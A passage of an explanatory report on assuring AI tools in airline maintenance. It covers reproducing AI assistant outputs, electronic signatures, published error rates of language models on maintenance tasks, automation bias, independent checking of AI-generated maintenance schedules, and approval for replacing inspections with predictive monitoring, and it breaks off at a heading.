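An investigator may also want to run the assistant again, but the original answer is often difficult to reproduce. Language models usually generate words partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests on aircraft maintenance, ran one family of models at the developer's recommended temperature of 0.6, at which the same question can produce different answers. A temperature of zero removes most of the variation, though small differences in computer arithmetic can still change a word.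 The supplier may also have replaced the model while keeping the product's name.

To rerun the model, the airline needs its exact version and settings, the instruction text and the passages the model retrieved. The airline should also save the output, which will show what the engineer saw even if the supplier has withdrawn the model. Scheduling software that stops searching after a fixed time can also be hard to rerun exactly, because a busier computer may reach a different plan in that time.

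### What a signature asserts

The FAA's *Electronic Signatures, Electronic Recordkeeping, and Electronic Manuals*, a December 2024 advisory circular, defines a signature as an individual's mark that authenticates an entry and signifies knowledge, approval, acceptance or obligation. The signature should be traceable to that individual.

An engineer who signs the deferral in effect asserts that the pack has this defect, the MEL item applies to this aircraft, its conditions hold and the time limit is right. To verify these claims, the engineer needs to test the pack, look up the installed part in the signed work records, and open the MEL in the airline's controlled library rather than rely on the copy in the assistant's window, which may be the same outdated copy that produced the answer. When the FAA updated its rules on manuals in 2023 to suit electronic formats, it decided that displaying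 the revision date was the most straightforward way to confirm that staff had the current version.

The engineer can check the model's proposal directly, so he or she does not need to know how the model derived it from the fault message. An engineer can't check a predictor's rating of a pump that way, so the airline needs tool qualification to support the rating, and the entry should state that the engineer relied on it.

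An electronic signature can be as simple as entering a personal code with the intention of signing. A digital signature adds cryptography. In outline, it works like this:

1. Software calculates a short fingerprint from the exact text of the entry.
2. It combines the fingerprint with a private key that belongs only to the engineer, which produces the signature.
3. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the text.

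A successful check of an entry's digital signature shows which key signed the entry and that nobody has altered the text since. If someone changes "15 March" to "22 March" after signing, the check fails. The check cannot show that the engineer opened the minimum equipment list (MEL), or which engineer signed if two share a smart card and its code.

Access control has to prevent that kind of sharing and also limit what each account can do. The assistant's account should be able to draft a deferral but not sign one. Engineers should correct a mistake by adding a new entry, and the people who administer the log should not be able to edit it. The software can also include the previous entry's fingerprint in each new log entry, which links the entries in a chain that breaks if one is deleted or changed. Someone with full access could rebuild the chain, so another department should hold a copy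 of the latest fingerprint.

European rules require a continuing airworthiness management organisation to protect its records from damage, alteration and theft. The FAA circular describes keeping separate backups and comparing electronic records with the documents from which staff entered the data. Following the circular is voluntary, but a US airline needs the FAA's authorisation to use electronic signatures and records for its legal duties. It also needs specific approval to give crews the minimum equipment list electronically.

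The extent of the FAA's authority here is disputed. According to ARSA's *Preventing Baseless Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, ARSA, which represents repair stations, and the Aircraft Electronics Association objected to a draft of the circular, arguing that the FAA was using guidance to require the agency's acceptance of electronic systems where the rules gave no basis for it. A draft change to the circular would remove the authorisation requirement for repair stations, but not for airlines.

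### How often language models are wrong about maintenance

How carefully the engineer should check the assistant's proposal depends partly on how often the assistant is wrong. Published tests give some idea of this, though none measured how often an assistant proposes the wrong deferral.

The test by Ha and colleagues is the closest to a technician's daily work. They used a language model to write 400 questions about the 961-page Cessna manual, and had two maintenance researchers and two certified technicians check them. The search ranked the right page first for 69% of the questions and in the top five for 93%. On diagrams, those figures fell to 47% and 84%.

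A second model then answered 100 of the questions using the five pages found for each one. The paper describes one failure, on a question about how to remove a VHF radio antenna. The search missed the page with the procedure but found the next page, which had only a diagram, and the model made up a five-step procedure from it. The answer left out the manual's first step, turning the master switch off. It also put disconnecting the cable before removing the screws, although disconnecting the cable is the last step in the manual.

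A technician might not notice anything wrong with such an answer. Overall, the answers scored 87% for similarity in meaning to the correct ones, but this does not mean they were 87% correct, because an answer that leaves out one safety step can still be very similar to the right one.

Zhang and colleagues asked AI models 7,969 multiple-choice questions about aircraft maintenance, and the models got between 57% and 69% right. The best model scored 82% on the mechanical systems of the Airbus A320 but only 54% on the Hawker 800XP business jet, so an airline should not assume that a good result on one aircraft type applies to another.

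They also tested how well models could tell whether a fault description matched an entry in the fault-isolation manual, which is close to the assistant's job in the pack example. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 87%. The data contained three non-matching pairs for every matching one, so answering "no" every time would have scored 75%. Only five of the 13 model set-ups did better.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested models on 300 questions about airport ground operations, regulations and general aviation knowledge. The best score rose gradually from about 75% in early 2025 to 82.7% for a model released in 2026. A small group of aviation professionals scored around 95% in an informal quiz at a conference. Models in both studies answered multiple-choice questions, whereas an airline's assistant would normally have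 the manual to search. An airline therefore still needs to test its own assistant on its own documents.

A tool can make checking easier by showing how uncertain it is. *Evidence-Grounded Decision Support for Aircraft Line Maintenance* (Dela Peña, Clariza and Aballiar-Vista, 2026) tested a conventional text classifier, which is simpler than a language model, on 4,430 defect reports from an FAA database. The classifier had to give each report the code for the right aircraft system or component. Its first choice was right for 51% of reports, and the right code was among its top three for 68%.

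They then applied conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a list designed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. The method uses a separate set of past reports to set a cut-off score that the right code usually exceeds, then lists every code above it. On later reports, the list contained the right code 91.9% of the time. Since the top three codes covered only 68%, nearly a quarter of the lists must have had more than three codes. A long list is inconvenient, but it shows the engineer that the tool has not narrowed the problem down much. The system can also withhold its answer and mark the case for human review. Performance fell at stations whose records the developers had held out of training, so the 90% figure may not hold at a new base.

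### Whether people catch the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of resulting error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as a ten-day limit that should be three days. They make errors of omission when they overlook a problem, such as an inspection missing from a plan, because the system did not flag it.

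*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the United States Military Academy with members of the public. Participants made an identification themselves, then saw advice and could change their answer. They switched to follow wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The experiment did not test errors of omission, so it offers little guidance on how well planners would spot a missing task.

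The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If an engineer can accept a deferral with one click but has to fill in a page to reject it, the screen favours acceptance.

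These results may overstate the problem for licensed engineers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed research on explainable AI and identified nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work. An engineer who could lose a licence has a strong reason to check the AI's output, but may not have the time or the documents to do it properly.

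According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A link to the MEL item makes checking easy, because the engineer can read the limit in seconds. A fluent paragraph about what a fault code means may only make a wrong answer more persuasive. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. The engineer could choose the MEL item first, and the software could then show whether the assistant chose the same one.

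The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of this bias, but calls this recognition of human fallibility vague. Awareness is also unlikely to help an engineer who has 20 seconds to make each decision.

### Testing whether the review is real

EASA warns that having a human in the loop is not enough, so it suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. An airline can test whether the role is realistic.

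The most direct test of the engineers' review is to seed errors. Suppose an airline inserts 40 wrong proposals into the engineers' normal work over several months, including outdated MEL revisions, wrong part numbers and missing conditions. The engineers catch 34 and miss six, or 15%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 6% to 30%, but the airline knows that review alone will not stop every error. Someone must hold the list of seeded errors and intercept any that get through before the aircraft leaves. Staff should know about the tests and that nobody will be punished for a miss. Some tests should take place on nights with bad weather and several aircraft out of service, when the engineers have the least time.

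The airline can measure automation bias separately in a training exercise. Engineers first choose a MEL item on their own, then see the assistant's proposal and give a final answer. The airline counts how often they abandon a correct first choice for a wrong proposal. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes the same measure, which separates the effect of the advice from mistakes people would have made anyway. It also notes mixed results from research on time pressure, so an airline should run the exercise both with and without a time limit.

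Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If engineers reject 2% of proposals, the assistant may be right 98% of the time, or the engineers may be accepting proposals with little checking. The airline needs a separate estimate of the assistant's error rate, for example from specialists who recheck a random sample. If they find that 5% of proposals are wrong, engineers must be accepting wrong proposals in at least 3% of cases, even if every override is justified. A fall in the override rate after the first few months also deserves attention because it could mean that the assistant has improved or that people have stopped checking.

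The log also shows how long each review took and what the engineer opened. If testing a pack, checking its part number and reading the MEL item takes at least ten minutes, an engineer who accepts a proposal 20 seconds after reporting to the aircraft cannot have done all three. A longer time is only weak evidence that the engineer did them, since the screen may have stayed open while the engineer did something else. An auditor should also try the review, using the same login and documents. If that login has no access to the work records, the engineer could not have checked the part number, even with more time.

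### How much to record

All this recording can make decisions worse, mostly by making people read and write everything that the software records. An engineer faced with 40 fields may scroll past the one that matters and sign at the bottom, and engineers soon start writing "as proposed" in a compulsory box for reasons. An investigator then has thousands of pages in which the outdated revision number is easy to miss.

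The log can be detailed for every deferral because it takes none of the engineer's time. The engineer should see and write more when the risk is higher. For a broken reading lamp, the legally required entry is enough. For the air-conditioning pack, the screen could show the minimum equipment list (MEL) revision and part number the assistant used beside the current ones, and highlight any difference. For an item that affects the flight controls, the airline might require the engineer to choose the MEL item before seeing the proposal, write a reason, and have a second person check the result against the original records. Planners could give reasons only when they override the scheduler or use an exception, such as working on both engines during one visit.

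This approach relies on rating the risk correctly in advance, which is not always possible. The pack fault looked like a routine loss of cooling until someone found the right part number and realised it was a loss of overheat protection. The log should therefore record the same fields for a decision about the reading lamp as for one about the flight controls, even if nobody ever looks at most of them.

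## Checking an AI maintenance schedule before it is issued

A planner reviewing a week's plan from a scheduler must check thousands of assignments, whereas an engineer reviewing a deferral compares one proposal with one MEL item. The assignments also affect one another because aircraft need the same hangar, staff and parts. Software has to do most of this checking, so someone must first write down exactly what makes a plan acceptable.

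### The scheduling problem

The scheduler assigns each task that falls due in the planning period to a slot, which is a particular shift in a particular hangar. In the table, *x*(*i*,*s*) is 1 if task *i* goes into slot *s* and 0 otherwise. For each limit on a task, *u* is the amount used since mechanics last did the work, *r* is the expected use per day, *d* is the number of days until the slot, and *L* is the approved limit.

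| Rule | In symbols | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Every due task gets one slot | Sum of *x*(*i*,*s*) over all slots = 1 | Nobody, while the task is in the maintenance programme |
| The work comes before every limit | *u* + *r* × *d* ≤ *L*, for flight hours, flights and days | Only someone with authority to grant an extension |
| Qualified staff are on shift | People needed ≤ people available, for each licence | The airline can add staff but can't waive the licence |
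| The hangar has room | Aircraft in the slot ≤ places | The airline, if it finds another hangar |
| Parts are in stock | Parts needed ≤ parts on hand by that date | The airline, if it buys or borrows more |
| Preferences, such as an even workload | A cost added to the objective | The airline |

A common objective is to minimise lost flying time, the sum of *L* − *u* − *r* × *d* in flight hours. An inspection done at 7,100 hours against a limit of 7,500 loses 400 hours.

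A maintenance check is due as soon as an aircraft reaches any one of its limits. *Aircraft Maintenance Check Scheduling Using Reinforcement Learning* (Andrade, Silva and colleagues, 2021) gives the limits for 45 Airbus A320-family aircraft. Their C-check, a package of heavy inspections that takes one to three weeks, is due after 7,500 flight hours, 5,000 flights or 730 days. At the fleet's average of 10.5 flight hours a day, an aircraft reaches the hour limit after 714 days. At 10 hours a day it would take 750 days, so the aircraft would reach the calendar limit first.

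More than 70% of the tasks on an A320 have intervals that don't match those of these large checks, according to *A novel decision support system for optimizing aircraft maintenance check schedule* (Deng, Santos and Verhagen, 2021). Even after the checks are scheduled, somebody has to fit each of these tasks into a suitable visit and confirm that it will be done by its due date.

Software can also treat an airline's preferences as if they were legal limits. Andrade and colleagues include a rule that C-checks must start at least three days apart, which some airlines want so that they can prepare staff and tools. If no slot before the due date satisfies this rule and has hangar space, the software schedules the check after the due date, using a tolerance of up to 500 flight hours. The airline needs permission from the authorities to use that tolerance, and any hours it uses are deducted from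 the next interval. The software may therefore schedule a check late just to keep a gap that the airline prefers. An assurer should make sure that the software relaxes such preferences before it uses the tolerance.

### How schedulers find a plan

Mathematical optimisation turns the rules into equations for a program called a solver. The solver typically starts with an easier version of the problem, in which a task can be half on Tuesday and half on Wednesday. No real plan can cost less than the answer to this version. The solver then tries putting the whole task on Tuesday and on Wednesday separately, and drops any option that can't lead to a cheaper plan than the best one found so far.

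Any plan the solver returns satisfies every rule in its equations, to within small rounding errors. If the solver finishes its search, it can also prove that no cheaper plan exists, or that no plan can satisfy the rules. If it runs out of time, it may return a plan that satisfies the rules but is not the cheapest, or no plan even though one exists. *A Column Generation based Heuristic for the Tail Assignment Problem* (2020) uses optimisation to decide which aircraft flies which route. One aircraft in its example needs a check within 150 flight hours and 500 flights, and no route may exceed either limit.

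*Optimisation of Aircraft Maintenance Schedules* (Urquhart, Rahimi and Tingas, 2025) uses evolutionary search to assign technicians to aircraft on the ground between flights. The search starts with a collection of 1,500 random plans. It repeatedly copies a good plan or combines two, makes a small random change, and keeps the result if it scores better than a plan already in the collection. It stops after scoring 200,000 plans.

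The program can't assign an unqualified technician, but it can break other rules, which adds penalty points to the plan's score. An unfilled staff position adds 1 point and an aircraft that finishes late adds 10, so a plan with nine unfilled positions scores better than a plan with one late aircraft. An airline would want the opposite ranking, since a late aircraft costs money but an unfilled position may mean that nobody does the work.

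Andrade and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning model on 200 practice runs. The model selects only which aircraft to schedule next. Ordinary code then puts that aircraft's check on the latest available day before it is due. The model loses reward for each flight hour wasted, ten times as much for each hour of tolerance used, and 100,000 points if the code can't find any day for the check.

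That last penalty exceeds all the flying time lost in the finished plan, roughly 62,000 hours, so it strongly discourages plans that leave out a check. But the model may still schedule an unfamiliar mix of aircraft in an order that leaves one without a slot.

Airlines can also combine these methods, which makes a solver's guarantee easy to misread. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, point out that the guarantee covers only the choices the learned model left open. Suppose a model first assigns each aircraft to a hangar and a solver then picks the nights. The solver might correctly report that no legal plan exists for those hangar assignments, even though moving one aircraft to another hangar would make one possible. An assurer should ask which choices the solver can change.

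### Feasibility and the due-date checker

Liu and colleagues classified 101 studies of scheduling with machine learning and found no common vocabulary for the controls between a model's output and the release of a schedule. They propose that three claims should support a release: the plan obeys the stated rules (feasibility), it is good enough by some measure (performance), and the evidence for the scheduler covers the present case (applicability). They add recovery, which covers what happens if a plan fails a check or isn't ready in time.

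In the studies they examined most closely, schedules were feasible because of how the scheduler built them or because a solver completed them. They found no direct evidence of a separately written program that checked the finished schedule. An airline that builds the independent due-date checker described earlier would therefore be doing more than most researchers have reported, although its arithmetic is simple.

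Suppose a task has 70 flight hours left, and the scheduler offers a hangar slot after six more days of flying. The plan appears legal because the scheduler's database shows the aircraft flying 11 hours a day, or 66 hours before the slot. But a new timetable has just begun, and the aircraft now flies 12 hours a day, so it would fly 72 hours and exceed the limit on the sixth day.

The checker reads the maintenance programme and the signed work records. It also takes the hours flown since the last inspection from the aircraft's technical log and the coming flights from the current timetable. Six days at 12 hours a day comes to 72 hours, which is over the limit, so the checker blocks the plan. A slot after five days, at 60 hours, would be legal.

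A checker that borrowed the scheduler's figure of 11 hours a day would approve the plan. Running it again each night with the hours actually flown would help, but only late in the week:

- After three days the aircraft has flown 36 hours and has 34 left. Three more days at 11 hours would take 33, so the plan still passes.
- After four days it has 22 hours left, and two more days at 11 hours would take exactly 22. The plan passes again.
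- After five days it has 10 hours left, and one more day would take 11. The checker finally blocks the plan, with a day to go and perhaps no hangar space.

With a margin, the checker catches the error earlier. If the airline requires every task to be done with at least 5 hours to spare, the limit on flying before the slot is 65 hours, and the checker rejects the plan even with the old figure of 11 hours a day. Without a margin, the plan had only 4 hours to spare, which an extra 40 minutes of flying a day would use up. The airline can choose the margin by comparing past six-day forecasts with the hours its aircraft actually flew. Slots further ahead need a larger margin because the forecast has more time to go wrong.

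The checker also needs to be based on an independent interpretation of the rules. Andrade and colleagues calculate a due date by adding the days an aircraft spends on the ground to all three limits: flight hours, flights and calendar days. That makes sense for flight hours and flights, which stop accumulating in the hangar, but calendar days normally keep passing. An aircraft that flies 10.5 hours a day usually reaches its hour limit first, so this would rarely affect its due date. One that flies very little could get a date that is too late, and a checker that used the same formula would accept it.

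Planners may move tasks after the scheduler produces its draft, so the checker should run on the final version. Engineers should test the checker with deliberately faulty plans, including plans with a task that is an hour overdue, a task that reaches its calendar limit before its other limits, and a task assigned to two slots. The airline should keep the checker's input data and result with the plan's decision record.

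### A task missing from the database

If a task is missing from the database, a due-date checker has no limit to compare with the plan and reports no error. Signed work records do not reveal the gap either, because they cover only work that was ordered.

A checker that reads the same input table as the scheduler can miss errors in that table. In the planning system that Deng, Santos and Verhagen built, a planner enters −1 as the next check for an aircraft that is about to leave the fleet, and the software schedules no more checks of that kind. If someone typed −1 in the wrong row, an aircraft that was staying would get no more of those checks, and the checker would treat the omission as correct.

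Southwest Airlines found a similar gap on 24 February 2015, when it discovered that it had missed inspections on 128 Boeing 737-700s, about a fifth of its fleet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southwest planes allowed back in service after being grounded for lapsed inspections* (2015), the inspections covered backup hydraulic systems that control the rudder if the main system fails. Aviation Week's *Southwest Probing Maintenance-Tracking Issue Behind Missed Inspections* reported that the airline's maintenance-tracking system lacked a required interval, and Southwest said it had inadvertently omitted the lowest of three intervals for the inspection.

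The airline was still investigating why the interval was missing, so these reports don't establish whether a person forgot to enter it or the software lost it. They also don't suggest that AI was involved. John Hansman, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, told the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the omission sounded like a tracking error, but he was an outside commentator. John Cox, a former 737 pilot who runs a safety consultancy, told the newspaper that pilots test the backup system at least once a day, which made a problem in flight extremely unlikely.

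A scheduler or checker that relied on the same tracking system would have missed the inspections too. To find such an error, the airline needs a person or a separate program to compare every interval in the database with the approved maintenance programme whenever either one changes. Counting tasks would not have been enough at Southwest if the inspection was still listed with its other two intervals, and comparing similar aircraft would not have helped if all 128 were missing the same interval.

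Comparing similar equipment can help reveal an error that affects only one item. Air India Express missed a deadline for replacing parts on an A320 engine under an airworthiness directive, a regulator's mandatory order to correct an unsafe condition. The Siasat Daily's *AI Express admits engine maintenance lapse after DGCA rap, says issue resolved* reported that the directive applied to two of the airline's engines, that the airline completed the work on one in time, and that it missed the deadline on the other because of a transfer of records in its monitoring software. Comparing the two engines' task lists after the transfer might have exposed the difference.

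But this is only the airline's explanation. Business Day's *Regulators warned Air India Express after it delayed changing engine parts* (2025) noted that the airline did not directly address the Indian aviation regulator's comment about altered records. If someone altered the records, a data comparison alone would not have solved the problem.

### Performance on an airline's data

A feasible plan can still be wasteful. Andrade and colleagues compared their scheduler with the airline's own estimates and with the method in *A practical dynamic programming based methodology for aircraft maintenance check scheduling optimization* (Deng, Santos and Curran, 2020), for 45 aircraft from September 2017 to December 2021. Dynamic programming divides a long schedule into stages and considers how each decision affects later choices.

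| | Airline's estimate | Dynamic programming | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-checks | 96 | 88 | 86 |
| Average flight hours between C-checks | Under 6,600 | 6,615 | 7,122 |
| C-checks that used tolerance | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| A-checks | 895–920 | 877 | 876 |
| Time to produce the plan | 3 days or more | 510 seconds | 781 seconds |

Deng, Santos and Curran estimated that their method would save $1.1 million to $3.4 million in maintenance costs over four years for a fleet of about 40 aircraft. Another method, described in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022), cut the number of C-checks by 9.8% and the need for extra hangar slots by 78.3% over four years, also on data from an A320-family fleet.

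These savings come from flying closer to the limits. The airline's average C-check came more than 900 hours before the 7,500-hour limit, or about 86 days at 10.5 hours a day. Reinforcement learning reduces the average gap to 378 hours, or 36 days. For A-checks, the learned plan leaves only about 33 hours on average, or three days. The unused hours that the scheduler tries to eliminate also protect the airline from errors in its forecasts. An airline that adopts a better scheduler may therefore need a more reliable checker.

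The comparison shows how well the methods could plan from estimates of each aircraft's average use. The study did not test what would have happened as those estimates changed. In 2020 the pandemic grounded much of the world's airline fleet. Aircraft that had been reaching their flight-hour limits first would then have reached their calendar limits first, and any plan made in 2017 would have needed reworking.

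According to Deng, Santos and Curran, the developers of a planning tool at Air Canada in the 1970s saw little value in calculating an optimal plan that could quickly become obsolete. Their tool still cut the time needed for a five-year plan from three weeks to a few hours. Computers can now recalculate a plan in minutes, which weakens the developers' objection, but each new plan has to be checked again.

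### Applicability and generated test cases

Urquhart and colleagues tested their evolutionary program on 60 computer-generated problems, each with 20 aircraft and 36 technicians, and ran it ten times on each problem. For every problem, at least one run produced a plan that assigned all the work to qualified staff and scheduled it to finish in time. This suggests that the method can find workable plans.

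The program was much less consistent from run to run. It succeeded in all ten runs on only 5 of the 40 problems with more ground time and 5 of the 20 with less. On each of the other 50 problems, at least one run left a staff position unfilled or an aircraft late. The paper describes the problems with more ground time as easier, although the program succeeded every time on a smaller share of them.

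An airline could run the program ten times and keep a plan with no penalties. That would make a poor result less likely, but it would not show that the plan is safe, because the score covers only the rules in the program. The test did not include due limits in flight hours, missing parts or technicians calling in sick, so a plan could get a perfect score even if an aircraft was already overdue for an inspection.

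When generating the test problems, the researchers kept the total work within a target range, typically 70–90% of the technicians' available hours, and discarded any attempt that fell outside it. Every problem turned out to have a solution, so the test can't show what the program does on a night with too much work, when an airline most needs it to report that no acceptable plan exists. The paper calls for tests with real airline data and with last-minute absences and repairs.

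Using real data doesn't fully solve this. Andrade and colleagues also created 100 variations of their airline's fleet by changing how much each aircraft had flown since its last checks. They trained the model on 90 variations and tested it on the other 10. The number of C-checks rose from 86 in the original plan to an average of about 90, and the plans used tolerance for an average of 1.3 C-checks and 0.7 A-checks. The researchers limited the changes to 10% because larger ones often left no feasible schedule. That limit was reasonable for comparing costs, but it removed many of the cases an assurer would want to see.

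An airline should test a scheduler on its own worst weeks, such as one with a closed hangar, several defective aircraft and a late parts delivery, and on cases where no legal plan exists. It can then record the input ranges it has tested and compare each day's inputs with them. If twice as many aircraft are out of service as in any test, or a new aircraft type has joined the fleet, experienced planners should review the plan more fully, even if it passes the due-date check.

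Experience in other industries offers limited reassurance. Liu and colleagues found four documented cases of learned schedulers in routine use, in assembly planning, chemical processing and chipmaking, but none in aviation. They also found less evidence on detecting conditions outside a scheduler's tested range, or revalidating it after a change, than on feasibility or performance.

### Recovery when a plan fails

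When the checker blocks a plan, the airline still needs one for that night. The simplest response is to rerun the scheduler with the failed assignment flagged. If the fault came from old data, someone must correct the data first, or the scheduler may make the same error with another aircraft.

Yesterday's plan can serve as a backup only if it passes the same checks with current data. The aircraft have flown since planners approved it, and the missing part or closed hangar that caused today's problem may affect it too. If neither plan passes, planners can schedule the most urgent tasks by hand and ground any aircraft whose work can't be finished before the limit.

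If planners need two hours to build and check a plan by hand, and the hangar needs its instructions by 18:00, they must stop waiting for the scheduler by 16:00. Liu and colleagues stress that a backup supports automatic release only if it can produce and recheck an acceptable plan before the deadline. They found little evidence that backups do this in practice. In one study, the researchers wrote a backup procedure but never needed it in their tests. At the computer maker Lenovo, planners could modify the software's schedules, but the study did not measure how often they had to or whether they finished in time. An airline can check whether its own planners would finish in time by disabling the scheduler during an exercise and timing them.

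Southwest's recovery in 2015 shows how much capacity an airline may need to catch up on missed inspections. Southwest had missed 128 inspections of about two hours each, or about 256 hours of work. The airline grounded the aircraft for six hours and cancelled about 80 flights that day. The FAA then assessed the risk and allowed Southwest to fly the aircraft for up to five days while it caught up. A scheduler could have planned the inspections within those five days, but only the FAA could let the aircraft fly before they were inspected.

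## Replacing a scheduled inspection with a prediction

In 2015 Southwest needed the FAA's permission to fly for up to five more days without an overdue inspection. An airline that wants to permanently stop an inspection because software now monitors the part is asking for much more. It needs maintenance credit, which is approval to change, reduce or replace a scheduled task based on a monitoring system.

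### An added warning and a replaced task

Suppose the invented airliner's maintenance programme has mechanics test each main hydraulic pump for internal leakage every 1,000 flight hours. The airline can use warnings from the model that monitors those pumps alongside the test without credit, but the model needs credit if the airline drops the test because of it.

The FAA's advisory circular AC 43-218, *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), makes a similar distinction. An airline can use monitoring data without authorisation for tasks that it sets itself and that do not affect airworthiness, but it needs authorisation to use the data to judge whether an aircraft is airworthy or to adjust its maintenance programme. The FAA grants that authorisation through entry D302 in the airline's operations specifications, which list what the airline may do.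 The equipment on the aircraft also needs a design approval for that use.

Some uses of monitoring data need authorisation even though they don't look like a cancelled inspection. The circular's examples include using the data to confirm that a system works, instead of opening a panel and testing it, and using it to carry out a procedure required for a deferral. Anyone who makes such a judgement must hold a mechanic's or repairman's certificate. An airline that has never applied for credit should therefore check whether its engineers already use monitoring data in these ways.

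These questions have not arisen for most monitoring systems. Rajamani writes in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation* (IVHM stands for integrated vehicle health management) that airlines adopted these systems mainly to save money, and that most had no effect on safety and so needed little attention from regulators.

Reducing inspection work does not necessarily make flying more dangerous. Rajamani reports that a major structural inspection took 4 million working hours on the Douglas DC-8, which first flew in 1958, and 66,000 on the much larger Boeing 747 about a decade later. He attributes much of the reduction to better methods of choosing which tasks to do.

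### Building the case for one pump

Meissner and colleagues list 14 objectives for a developer who wants maintenance credit, from identifying the monitored part's failure modes to training the people who will use the results. For the hydraulic pump, the work might go as follows.

The developer first identifies the pump's failure modes, or the ways it can fail, and how severe each one is. Suppose there are two. Internal wear makes the pump leak and gradually lose pressure, but the standby pump can take over. A crack in the housing can burst it and drain the fluid that both pumps need, so the crew loses the whole hydraulic system. The FAA wants severity settled first because it determines the standards for the rest of the monitoring system. If the monitoring fulfils an airworthiness limitation or directive, the FAA classes the related failure as critical by default.

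The developer next examines the present inspection, which may find more than its title suggests. A mechanic who tests the pump for leakage also has the panel open and may notice a cracked housing or a chafed pipe. The developer must establish which of these findings the maintenance programme relies on. The model could receive credit for the leakage test while the airline keeps a separate inspection of the housing. The FAA does not allow monitoring to replace a required inspection item, which is work that must be inspected by someone other than the person who did it.

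The third task is to trace the data from the sensor to the planner's screen. A sensor read once a minute could miss a pressure ripple that lasts a fraction of a second. Under the circular, the holder of the design approval, usually the manufacturer, sets minimum sampling rates and limits on missing data. Ground computers should meet accuracy and integrity requirements equivalent to those for the rest of the system.

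Meissner and colleagues describe a solution from helicopter monitoring for ground computers that run ordinary commercial software. The operator relies on a satisfactory service history and an independent means of verification, such as physical inspections or a second computer with different software. Once the operator has enough experience, it can stop the independent verification with the regulator's approval.

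The developer must then decide when the model should give a warning. Suppose the pump needs replacing when its wear reaches 75 on a scale of 100, and the model estimates 80, give or take 15. Meissner and colleagues suggest that an alert might wait until the lower end of the range passes the limit. Here the lower end is 65, so the planner would get no alert, even though the pump is probably past its limit. That rule reduces false alarms and may suit a model used in addition to the inspection. If the model replaces the inspection, it would be safer to warn when the upper end reaches 75, at an estimate of 60.

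The warning must also come early enough to replace the pump before it fails. Suppose the mechanic's leakage test can detect wear 1,500 flight hours before failure, so a test every 1,000 hours gives at least one chance to find it. The sensors detect wear only in the last 120 hours, but they check on every flight. The aircraft flies ten hours a day, so the airline has 12 days to act. If the data take a day to arrive, and obtaining a new pump and a hangar slot takes up to nine more, two days remain. The model can be less sensitive than the mechanic's test and still work, but only if each of these steps stays within its allotted time.

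### Validation, introduction and fallback

Validation is difficult because nobody can safely put a failing pump on a passenger flight to test whether the model detects the fault. An airline also can't run every aircraft through a longer inspection interval before asking for approval to use it. The helicopter guidance that Meissner and colleagues describe requires direct evidence for failures classed as major or hazardous, which can come from service experience, trials on aircraft, or seeded tests, in which engineers introduce a defect on a test rig and let it grow. For minor failures, the case can rely more on analysis and engineering judgement. The guidance provides no way to obtain credit for failures that could be catastrophic.

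Rajamani considers workshop findings the most direct check on a model. When mechanics take apart a pump that the model flagged, they can see whether it was worn. The airline should also have them examine some pumps that the model rated healthy, or it will find false alarms but not missed defects.

A controlled introduction runs the model alongside the existing test. Mechanics should do the test without seeing the prediction, so it does not influence them. This can take a long time. A fleet of 40 aircraft with two monitored pumps each, flying ten hours a day, produces about 290 tests a year. If one test in 200 finds a real defect, that is about three defects every two years, and collecting 50 would take 34 years. Several airlines would therefore have to pool their results, and the developer would have to show that the airlines' pumps and flying conditions are similar enough.

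The airline also needs a fallback for missing data. The FAA says the airline may have to return to the manual task. But if a pump has gone 3,000 flight hours without a leakage test because the airline had credit, it is already 2,000 hours past the old interval when the data stop. The approved procedure therefore has to state how long the aircraft may fly on its last valid reading. In this example, the limit could be no more than the two spare days, or 20 flight hours, and the due-date checker should enforce it like any other limit.

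If the fault is in the ground server, all 80 pumps lose monitoring at once. At two hours per test, the airline would face 160 hours of work in two days, more than half of what Southwest had to catch up on. The MEL does not help, because it covers the monitoring equipment on the aircraft but not on the ground. The airline has to keep enough trained mechanics and test equipment for a job it rarely does. It may also need the manual task again when it sells the aircraft, because the next operator may not be authorised to use the model.

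### How well mechanics inspect

A model that replaces an inspection needs a fair comparison with the inspectors who now do the work. Manufacturers design aircraft structures to carry their loads even with barely visible damage. Meissner and colleagues explain that "barely visible" covers dents up to the depth that a scheduled inspection has a 90% chance of finding.

Human inspectors' detection rates vary more than a single figure suggests. In one experiment, people found about 70% of small dents on dirty, poorly lit surfaces and 96% of larger dents on clean, well-lit ones. Another found a range of 70% to 98%, depending on inspection speed, the number of visual distractions and the direction in which people looked. When inspectors take more time, they miss fewer defects, with the fastest improvement at first, but they raise steadily more false alarms. One method of estimating human error gives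 a rate of 0.7% to 4.5% for a routine, well-practised task, even in good conditions.

Most of these results concern visual inspection, so they are weak evidence about pressure tests. They do show that the choice of baseline matters a lot. A model that finds 96% of defects looks far better than an inspector in a dim hangar but no better than one with good light and a clean surface. Before buying the model, an airline could find out how many more defects its inspectors would catch if it washed the aircraft and improved the lighting.

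### A comparison over 10,000 inspections

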